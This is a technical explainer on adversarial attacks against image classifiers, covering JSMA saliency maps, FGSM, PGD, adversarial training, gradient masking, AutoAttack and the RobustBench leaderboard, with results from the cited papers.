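For a target class t, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target's output with respect to feature i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The saliency map gives feature i the score

aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A feature gets a positive score only if increasing it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. For an attack that decreases features instead, the attacker reverses both sign conditions.

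The paper defines the map with the probabilities F, but its experiments use the logits Z. Papernot and colleagues switched because the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the map less accurate. Because probabilities always add up to 1, using them makes bᵢ equal to −aᵢ, so the two conditions are equivalent and the score is aᵢ². Logits have no fixed sum, so a pixel can raise the target's logit and the other logits together, and the condition on bᵢ excludes such pixels.

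With logits, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. It adds up the derivatives of two pixels and applies the same test to the totals. The paper gives this example:

| | Target derivative | Sum of other derivatives | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | no |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | no |
| p and q together | 4.5 | −5.9 | yes |

Pixel p scores zero alone because increasing it slightly raises the outputs for the other classes, and pixel q does because increasing it slightly lowers the target output. Together they score 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. The single-pixel conditions are strict enough to reject both, even though raising p by one unit would improve the target by 4.9 relative to the sum of the other outputs, and raising q would improve it by 5.5. Larger groups would allow more combinations, but the number of groups to check grows quickly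 with group size.

### The search loop

The attacker sets a target t, a step θ and a limit Υ, the largest share of pixels that the attack may change. At the start, every pixel is in the search set. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and choose the pair with the highest score.
3. Change both pixels by θ.
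4. Remove either pixel from the search set if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image. Stop if its label is t, if the attack has reached the limit Υ, or if the search set is empty.

Each round changes two pixels, so a limit of 14.5% on a 784-pixel image allows 56 rounds and at most 112 changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues used a step of θ = +1 after finding that smaller steps required more pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, this step turns any pixel fully white, and the attack then removes that pixel from the search set. The attack never undoes a change, even if a later round makes it unnecessary, so it may change more pixels than it needs to.

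Like FGSM and PGD, JSMA has a fixed limit on the perturbation, but it stops as soon as the network assigns the image to the target class. The number of changed pixels therefore varies from image to image, as the size of the perturbation does in a minimum-norm attack.

### The LeNet experiment

The network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 500 units, and it classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. In a first trial with one image of each digit and no limit on the number of pixels changed, the attack made the network misclassify every image as each of the nine other digits, whether it brightened pixels or darkened them.

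The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for a total of 270,000 attempts. At Υ = 14.5% and θ = +1, 97.10% succeeded, and the rate was almost the same for all three sets. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. The average over all attempts was 4.44%.

The hardest digits to turn into another digit were 0, 2 and 8, and the easiest were 1, 7 and 9. The hardest targets were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. This is probably because the attack could only add white, so it could close the gaps in a 1 or a 7 to make a different digit but could not erase the extra strokes of an 8. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult source-target pairs needed more pixels to leave the original class. After that, all pairs needed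 a similar number of pixels to reach the target.

Darkening pixels worked much less well than brightening them. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to assign any class. There are also fewer pixels to darken, since most of an MNIST image is already black.

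They also tried to predict which attacks would be difficult. Their "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of features with a positive score in the saliency map before the first change. The closer it is to 1, the fewer useful features the attacker has at the start. To test it, they ran the attack with nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% and combined the average number of changed pixels and the success rates into one measure of hardness for each pair of digits. The two measures gave similar heat maps. But the adversarial distance ignores the size of the scores, so an image with a few very influential pixels could look safer than it is.

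### How visible the changes are

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether the altered digits were still readable. The researchers asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. The three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, or 461 in total, so some people may have taken part more than once.

Participants identified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They identified about 90% of altered digits correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% above that level. That threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most the main experiment allowed. Most of its successful images should therefore have remained readable, especially since they had only 32 changed pixels on average. In a separate test of the step size, participants did as well as on unaltered digits when θ was between −0.7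 and +0.7, and slightly worse at −1 and +1. Smaller steps are harder to see, but the attack needs more of them.

A person can read an altered digit correctly and still notice that it has been altered. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) point out in *When Not to Classify* that the JSMA study never asked people whether an image looked tampered with. In their own MNIST experiments, JSMA left extra white pixels that looked like salt-and-pepper noise, and they thought some altered 3s and 5s might leave a person unsure of the digit. FGSM left visible "ghost" patterns on MNIST, but they could not see its perturbations on CIFAR-10. They ran FGSM with very small steps, presumably many of them, so their images are little evidence of how visible a single step of 0.25 would be.

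A very simple program can detect the white specks, because an ordinary handwritten digit usually forms one connected white region and JSMA adds isolated ones. Miller and colleagues counted the regions in each image and got an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen attacked image had a higher count than a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time, with ties counted as half. Comparing the number of white pixels with what is normal for a digit gave 0.95. Papernot and colleagues had already noticed in 2015 that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in attacked images than in clean ones.

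These detectors depend on the clean black background of MNIST. Miller and colleagues found JSMA harder to detect on CIFAR-10, where an unusual pixel is less likely to stand out. An attacker who knew about the region counter could restrict the search to pixels that touch existing strokes, though this might require changing more pixels.

JSMA also adds more white than it needs to make the network output the target digit. When Papernot and colleagues ran it on a completely black image, they could clearly recognise the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own ℓ0 attack and could not recognise any of the digits.

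### Norms compared with FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST. The saliency-map attack changed an average of 32 pixels in the LeNet experiment. The table compares the largest perturbation that FGSM can produce at this ε with one that changes 32 pixels by at most 1 each.

| Measure | FGSM, ε = 0.25 | JSMA, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | at most 784 | 32 |
| ℓ1 | at most 196 | at most 32 |
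| ℓ2 | at most 7 | at most 5.66 |
| ℓ∞ | at most 0.25 | at most 1 |

JSMA's perturbation is much smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, while FGSM's is smaller in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 lengths are too close to rank without measuring them, because clipping makes FGSM's actual perturbation smaller. If only 512 pixels moved by the full 0.25 and the rest stayed still, FGSM's ℓ2 length would be 5.66, the same as that of 32 pixels going from black to white. With fewer than 512, it would be smaller. The ℓ1 ranking is more certain, since FGSM would have to move fewer than 128 pixels by the full 0.25 for its ℓ1 length to fall below JSMA's 32.

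The comparison also changes for images that are hard to attack. Turning 49 pixels from black to white gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 7, and the limit of 112 pixels allows a norm of up to 10.6.

The published success rates do not show which attack is stronger, because they come from different networks and define success differently. JSMA's 97.10% counts only inputs classified as the chosen wrong label, while FGSM's 89.4% error rate counts any wrong label.

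Carlini and Wagner ran targeted versions of both attacks on the same networks, with no upper limit on perturbation size. For FGSM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image. The table gives each attack's success rate and the mean size of its successful perturbations, measured in changed pixels for JSMA and in ε for FGSM.

| Data and target | JSMA, using logits | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
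| MNIST, easiest class | 100%, 20 pixels | 100%, ε = 0.22 |
| MNIST, random class | 100%, 56 pixels | 42%, ε = 0.26 |
| MNIST, hardest class | 98%, 180 pixels | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 100%, 20 pixels | 99%, ε = 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10, random class | 100%, 58 pixels | 51%, ε = 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 100%, 150 pixels | 1%, ε = 0.34 |

JSMA reached a chosen class far more reliably than FGSM. It recomputes its derivatives after changing each pair of pixels, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. But for the hardest MNIST targets JSMA changed 180 pixels, which is 23% of the image and well above the level at which people began to misread the digits. This experiment set no limit on the number of changed pixels, which probably also helps to explain why a random target took 56 pixels here, compared with an average of 32 in the 2015 LeNet experiment. There, an attempt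 that needed 150 pixels counted as a failure and was left out of the average.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM's perturbations are much smaller in ℓ2. A step of 0.015 in all 3,072 colour values has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.83. Changing twenty values exceeds that norm if the root-mean-square change is above 0.19, and JSMA pushes each value it selects to the end of the scale. The two attacks are close in ℓ2 on MNIST because FGSM needs large steps there.

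### Weighted and Taylor saliency maps

The saliency map gives changes in all logits equal weight, which can make JSMA reject a very useful pixel. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. That class may still have almost no chance of becoming the label, but its increase can make bᵢ positive, and JSMA then rejects the pixel. Using probabilities instead of logits avoids this problem but does not always help. In their tests with random targets, it reduced the number of changed pixels from 56 to 45 on MNIST but raised it from 58 to 110 on CIFAR-10.

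*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) introduces Weighted JSMA, which still uses logits but multiplies the derivative of each competing logit by that class's current probability Fₖ before summing. If the least likely class has a probability of 0.0001, its increase of 15 adds only 0.0015 to the sum. The same weights appear in the gradient of the targeted loss, so the weighted conditions, unlike the original ones, guarantee that raising the chosen pixel slightly will raise the target's probability, or at least not lower it.

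Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, the most the pixel's value can still increase. A pixel at 0.95 with a derivative of 4 can contribute only about 0.2, whereas a black pixel with a derivative of 1 can contribute about 1. If the other terms are equal, Taylor JSMA therefore ranks the black pixel higher, while Weighted JSMA ranks it lower.

Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image, targeting each wrong class in turn. They allowed 56 rounds, or 112 changed features, on both datasets, and counted each colour channel as a feature.

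| Attack | MNIST success | Mean features changed | CIFAR-10 success | Mean features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attempts. Taylor JSMA succeeded on many difficult cases where JSMA failed. These cases probably raise its average, so its real advantage may be larger than nine features.

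JSMA succeeded in 87.34% of attempts, almost ten points below the 97.10% reported in 2015 for the same network design and the same limit. Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to their network's better training. It classified 99.49% of the test images correctly, and when they attacked a second network with 98.94% accuracy, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts. Test accuracy cannot fully explain the gap, because the 2015 network had 99.41%, nearly as much as the more resistant one. The 2015 success rate is better understood as a result for one trained network than as a property of the attack.

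Training on attacked images gave limited protection. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 JSMA examples to the training set, the attack's success rate fell by 7.2% and the average share of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. After Combey and colleagues added 20,000, JSMA's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, but Taylor JSMA still succeeded in 85.08% of attempts.

### A direct comparison with FGSM

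NT-TJSMA, a non-targeted form of Taylor JSMA, looks for pairs of pixels that lower the logit of the current class and raise the probability-weighted logits of the others. Combey and colleagues compared it with FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign images in 43 classes. They removed the limit on the number of features for NT-TJSMA. They tried several values of ε for FGSM and kept the one with the best results.

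| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NT-TJSMA | 100% | 13.58 | 3.49 |
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.75 | 93.2% | 227.21 | 12.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | NT-TJSMA | 100% | 13.33 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 88.2% | 150.85 | 2.74 |
| GTSRB | NT-TJSMA | 100% | 15.01 | 2.88 |
| GTSRB | FGSM, ε = 0.9 | 99.5% | 1,522.31 | 32.54 |

The saliency attack always succeeded and had a much lower ℓ1 norm than FGSM on all three datasets. Combey and colleagues also claim a lower ℓ2 norm, but this does not hold on CIFAR-10, where they report 2.93 for NT-TJSMA and 2.74 for FGSM.

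The budgets on MNIST and GTSRB make FGSM look worse than it needs to. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, so steps of 0.75 and 0.9 are far from subtle. As in the comparison with DeepFool, all images shared one ε. With a separate ε for each image, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean of only 0.22 to reach the easiest wrong class on their MNIST network. The CIFAR-10 result is the most informative of the three because a step of 0.05 is a plausible budget. There, NT-TJSMA's perturbations had about an eleventh of the ℓ1 norm of FGSM's and a similar ℓ2 norm, and its success rate was higher.

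Clipping shortened the perturbation much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a step of 0.75 would have an ℓ2 length of 21 without clipping, but the measured mean was 12.80. On CIFAR-10, the unclipped length would be 2.77, almost the same as the measured 2.74, because the step is small and fewer colour values lie near the ends of the scale.

### The cost of searching pairs

FGSM needs only one gradient, whereas each round of JSMA needs new derivatives and a search through all the remaining pairs of features. The derivatives take fairly little computation because the map uses only aᵢ and bᵢ, which require two backward passes whatever the number of classes. The search takes more, because n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 306,936 for an MNIST image. A full run of 56 rounds checks up to 17 million pairs.

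The search over pixel pairs is manageable for small images. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per example on a machine with a graphics processor. Combey and colleagues took 3,964 seconds to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time with JSMA and 2,797 seconds with the Taylor version, which needed fewer rounds. Processing the images in batches of 1,000 cut the time to about 250 seconds for either attack. Tables and network-traffic records usually have far fewer features than images, so the search is rarely an obstacle there; 40 features, for example, form only 780 pairs.

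The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and 4.7 million pairs, about 15 times as many pairs as an MNIST image. The 299 × 299 colour images that Inception v3 takes have about 36 billion pairs each, about 117,000 times as many as an MNIST image. The search has to go through the pairs again in every round.

Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet because searching all pairs of pixels would take, by their estimate, 2³⁶ operations per step. When they searched single pixels instead, the success rate dropped sharply. The 0% success rate they list for JSMA on ImageNet means only that the attack required too much computation to run. The weighted and Taylor versions search the same pairs, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that these versions do not scale to large images either. Later sparse attacks choose pixels in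 ways that are practical for large images.

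## Projected gradient descent on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step in small increments, computing a new gradient before each one. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and no search through pairs of features, so PGD also runs on large images where JSMA is too slow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to attack networks and to train networks that resist attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues as well, and call PGD the most popular white-box attack of its time.

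### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. FGSM approximates the inner maximum with one step, and PGD with many.

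If the true inner maximum of the loss is low for an input, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that input. In practice, training only lowers the loss at the points the attack finds. With a weak attack, the network can learn to do well at those points while points with higher loss remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch with the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs while holding the perturbations fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for a smooth loss with a single worst perturbation, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbation. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily. With seven PGD steps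 per batch, training takes about eight times as many forward and backward passes as usual.

### The loop and its projections

For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack on one input runs as follows:

1. Move every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid range of feature values.
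5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, keeping the best point found.
6. Restart from new random points if the compute budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

Other norms require a different step and projection. The best step of a given length is the same as for a linear score whose weights are the current gradient g.

| Norm | Step of size α | Projection onto the budget ε | Resulting perturbation |
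|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α in every feature, with the sign of g | Clip each change to between −ε and ε | Dense, with many changes at or near ε |
| ℓ2 | αg/‖g‖₂ | If ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ | Dense, but most changes are small |
| ℓ1 | α in the one feature with the largest gradient | If ‖δ‖₁ exceeds ε, shrink all changes by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they add up to ε | Sparse |

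Suppose a step has produced δ = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the projection gives (0.25, −0.25, 0.2, 0). The ℓ2 length of δ is 0.7, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.35 halves every entry and gives (0.3, −0.15, 0.1, 0). The absolute changes add up to 1.1, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 shrinks each of them by 0.2 and gives (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0). Only the ℓ1 projection sets a changed feature back to zero.

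An ℓ1 attack that starts at the original input and moves one feature per step can change at most 40 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image in 40 steps. It wastes steps unless it skips pixels that are already at the limit of their range.

The ℓ∞ perturbation is about as dense as FGSM's but less uniform. If the gradient at a pixel keeps its sign, the perturbation there ends at ε or −ε, as in FGSM. If the sign changes, the perturbation may end anywhere in between.

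Clipping to the valid range never takes a perturbation outside its budget, because the original input is valid and so clipping never increases the change to any component. Projecting onto the budget and then clipping to the range therefore gives an allowed point, which is the nearest one under ℓ∞ but not always under ℓ2 or ℓ1.

### Steps must cover the budget

A PGD attack with K steps of size α can move the input at most Kα from its starting point, measured in the attack's norm. If the attack starts at the original input, it can use its full perturbation budget ε only if Kα is at least ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01, which can cover a distance of 0.4, more than the budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, which can cover 14, more than the budget of 8.

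A random start increases the distance the steps may need to cover. A pixel that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach +ε, which is 0.6 for the MNIST budget and 16 for the CIFAR-10 one. Neither setting allows that much movement. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 cannot bring a value that starts below −6 up to +8, and a uniform start puts one value in eight below −6. The shortfall matters less on MNIST, since a black pixel cannot start below zero.

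More recent evaluations often set the step size in proportion to the perturbation budget ε. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses steps of ε/10, so the steps add up to 2ε in its 20-step attack and 10ε in its 100-step attack.

An attack can cause an ordinary network to make many errors without using its full perturbation budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and compared FGSM with PGD at several budgets. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start, so no pixel could move more than 0.2 from its random starting value.

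| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | PGD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | none |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 points |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 points |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 points |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 points |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 points |

At ε = 0.30, PGD still did better than FGSM, although its steps could not add up to the full budget. The network had no defence, so most images needed a much smaller perturbation. On a robust network, the same settings could make the accuracy look too high. In the table, the attacks differ most at intermediate budgets, since neither has much effect at 0.05 and both fool almost every image at 0.30. The random start hardly mattered, as accuracy at 0.15 stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% over five seeds.

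An attack can cover the budget without converging. Croce and Hein found that the loss soon levels off under a fixed step size, and that running more iterations often does not make up for a poorly chosen step size. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) propose checking how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten iterations. If the share is 1% or more, they treat the attack as unfinished and recommend a larger step or more iterations.

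### The 2017 networks

Mądry and colleagues used an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut this to 6.4%. They then trained the same design on PGD examples and attacked it with the same ε.

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
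|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Evaluating with FGSM alone would have given an error of 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack. Going from 1 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps, and going from 40 to 100 steps lowered it by 1.4 points with a single run. The restarts took 20 times the computation and the longer run only 2.5 times, so the extra steps lowered accuracy more per unit of added computation. The strongest attack computed 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

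On CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. A version of the network one-tenth as wide reached a similar 43.7% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy fell further, from 92.7% to 79.4%. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same designs could learn the task from clean images.

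### Why training on FGSM examples failed

PGD fooled the network in the middle row of the CIFAR-10 table every time, even though the network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the defence look almost complete. On the ordinary network, the two attacks differ only in how thoroughly they break it, but on an adversarially trained network the difference can show whether training removed the harmful perturbations or only stopped one attack from finding them.

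FGSM computes one perturbation per image from the true label, always with full-size steps. A network can therefore learn to recognise the pattern and recover the label from it. This effect, called label leaking, can make accuracy higher under attack than without one. For small ε, the loss is often close to linear within the budget, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues consider it a reasonable attack to train against. At larger ε, the network's loss can curve so that the gradient at the original image points away from the perturbations that raise the loss most.

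Their transfer experiments support this reading. They made FGSM examples on one network and tested them on another. The FGSM-trained network was 53.7% accurate on examples made on an ordinary network of the same design, but 95.1% accurate on examples made with its own gradients. This is the reverse of the expected order, because an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute. The PGD-trained network was 85.6% accurate on the transferred examples and 56.1% on its own, as expected.

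The gap between FGSM and PGD can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. If the gap is small, the loss may be nearly linear within the budget, or both attacks may be failing for the same reason.

### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks, which they call first-order attacks. As evidence, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the perturbation budget, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. Any much higher maxima therefore had to be hard to reach by following gradients.

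They also ran PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly. On the PGD-trained networks, this attack was slightly weaker than PGD on cross-entropy. After 40 steps on MNIST, it left 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it left 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy. These results fit the conjecture, but the networks were their own and had been trained against PGD on cross-entropy. Other defences are a harder test of the conjecture because their gradients can be much less useful to an attacker.

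### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look more robust than it is. One cause is simply the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − F_y)∇ₓZ_y + Σₖ≠ᵧ Fₖ ∇ₓZₖ,

where F_y is the probability of the true class. When F_y is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and every term nearly vanishes.

If the true class in a two-class classifier leads by 2 in the logits, its probability is 0.88 and the gradient is easy to compute. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no labels, but it raises the lead to 200 and lowers the other class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. PGD can work with tiny gradients because it uses only their sign, but the sign of zero is zero, so the input does not change.

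Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD with 100 iterations achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which again leaves every label unchanged, made the same attack far more effective.

Pintor and colleagues describe several other ways gradient attacks can fail and a remedy for each. If part of the model is not differentiable, the attacker can replace its derivative with that of the identity function during the backward pass. If the model adds random noise, averaging over many runs gives a more useful gradient. If the attack gets stuck in a flat region, a different loss may help. To detect such regions, they run the attack with no limit on the perturbation. This attack should always succeed because the search space then contains images of every class, so a failure means there is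 a problem with the search.

Some failures come from the attack's implementation rather than the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the network. Keeping the best point, as in the loop above, fixes this with almost no extra computation.

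### What AutoAttack added

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. An input counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically to search widely at first and more locally later. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to span the allowed perturbation range in one step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising.

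One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its untargeted form is

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, this loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, the same value, so the scale of the logits cannot mask the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

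The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, where it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Across the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average accuracy from 54.84% to 50.47%. Keeping cross-entropy and replacing fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered it only to 54.00%.

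The table shows how each attack performed on four of the networks. The last network uses a defence by Xiao and colleagues built on k-winners-take-all, an activation function that passes on only the k largest values in a layer.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
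| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Mądry's conjecture is fairly well supported by results on his group's CIFAR-10 network. Accuracies under three different gradient attacks were within half a point of each other, and accuracy under the full set of attacks was only three points below the 47.04% previously reported for the network. On the MNIST network, random search reduced accuracy more than any gradient attack in the set. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only gradient attacks, but resisting PGD was evidently not enough to resist an attacker with less information.

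The conjecture does not hold for all networks. On the Atzmon network, accuracy under APGD was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with targeted DLR, although both versions use only gradients. No single attack is reliable either, since FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on the Atzmon network but had no effect on the Xiao network, whose clean accuracy was 79.28%.

### The leaderboard since 2020

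RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences. In late 2020, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ε = 8/255 listed a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the Mądry network and 65.87% for the best entry. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

By July 2026, the highest figure on this leaderboard was 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 98 robust models from the leaderboard. A very large residual network, WideResNet-94-16, achieved it with an added operator, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The network's clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. Across the models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average than in the ordinary networks.

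These robust accuracies are still only upper bounds. *RobustBench* therefore invites evaluations with adaptive attacks (attacks designed for a particular defence), especially where AutoAttack appears to have overestimated robustness.

Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible at this budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% by choosing model and dataset sizes that made the best use of computation and by training on better synthetic images. People who were shown the attacked images that the network still got wrong also misclassified many of them. The attack had changed the content of those images enough that the original label was no longer a fair test. Part of the network's remaining 26% error is therefore probably due to the ℓ∞ budget, under which all changes of up to 8/255 count as harmless.

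### From one norm to another

Training against ℓ∞ attacks guarantees little robustness under other norms. Because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, a network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.3 also resists every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.3. Above 0.3 in ℓ2 norm, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels and exceed 0.3 in each. The same argument applies to ℓ1.

Mądry and colleagues reported robustness well beyond this minimum. Their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, kept fairly good accuracy against PGD even with ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5, which they noted could also confuse people. If this robustness were real, ℓ∞ training would have protected the network against ℓ2 perturbations 15 times larger than the guaranteed size.

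Their inspection of the network suggests that gradient masking explains at least part of the result. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter followed by a ReLU computes max(0, ax − b) for each pixel x, so it outputs zero until the pixel passes a threshold. This is a sound defence against small changes. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, raising a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect after the first layer.

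The gradient for that pixel is also exactly zero, and an ℓ2 attack moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so PGD does not change the black pixels. Yet an ℓ2 length of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 of them white, since √20 ≈ 4.47, and each would easily pass the threshold. A random start does not help much, because noise of length 4.5 spread over 784 pixels moves each by only about 0.16. An attack that tries large changes without following gradients could find perturbations that PGD misses. Square Attack's success on the group's MNIST network, even within the ℓ∞ budget, is consistent with this.

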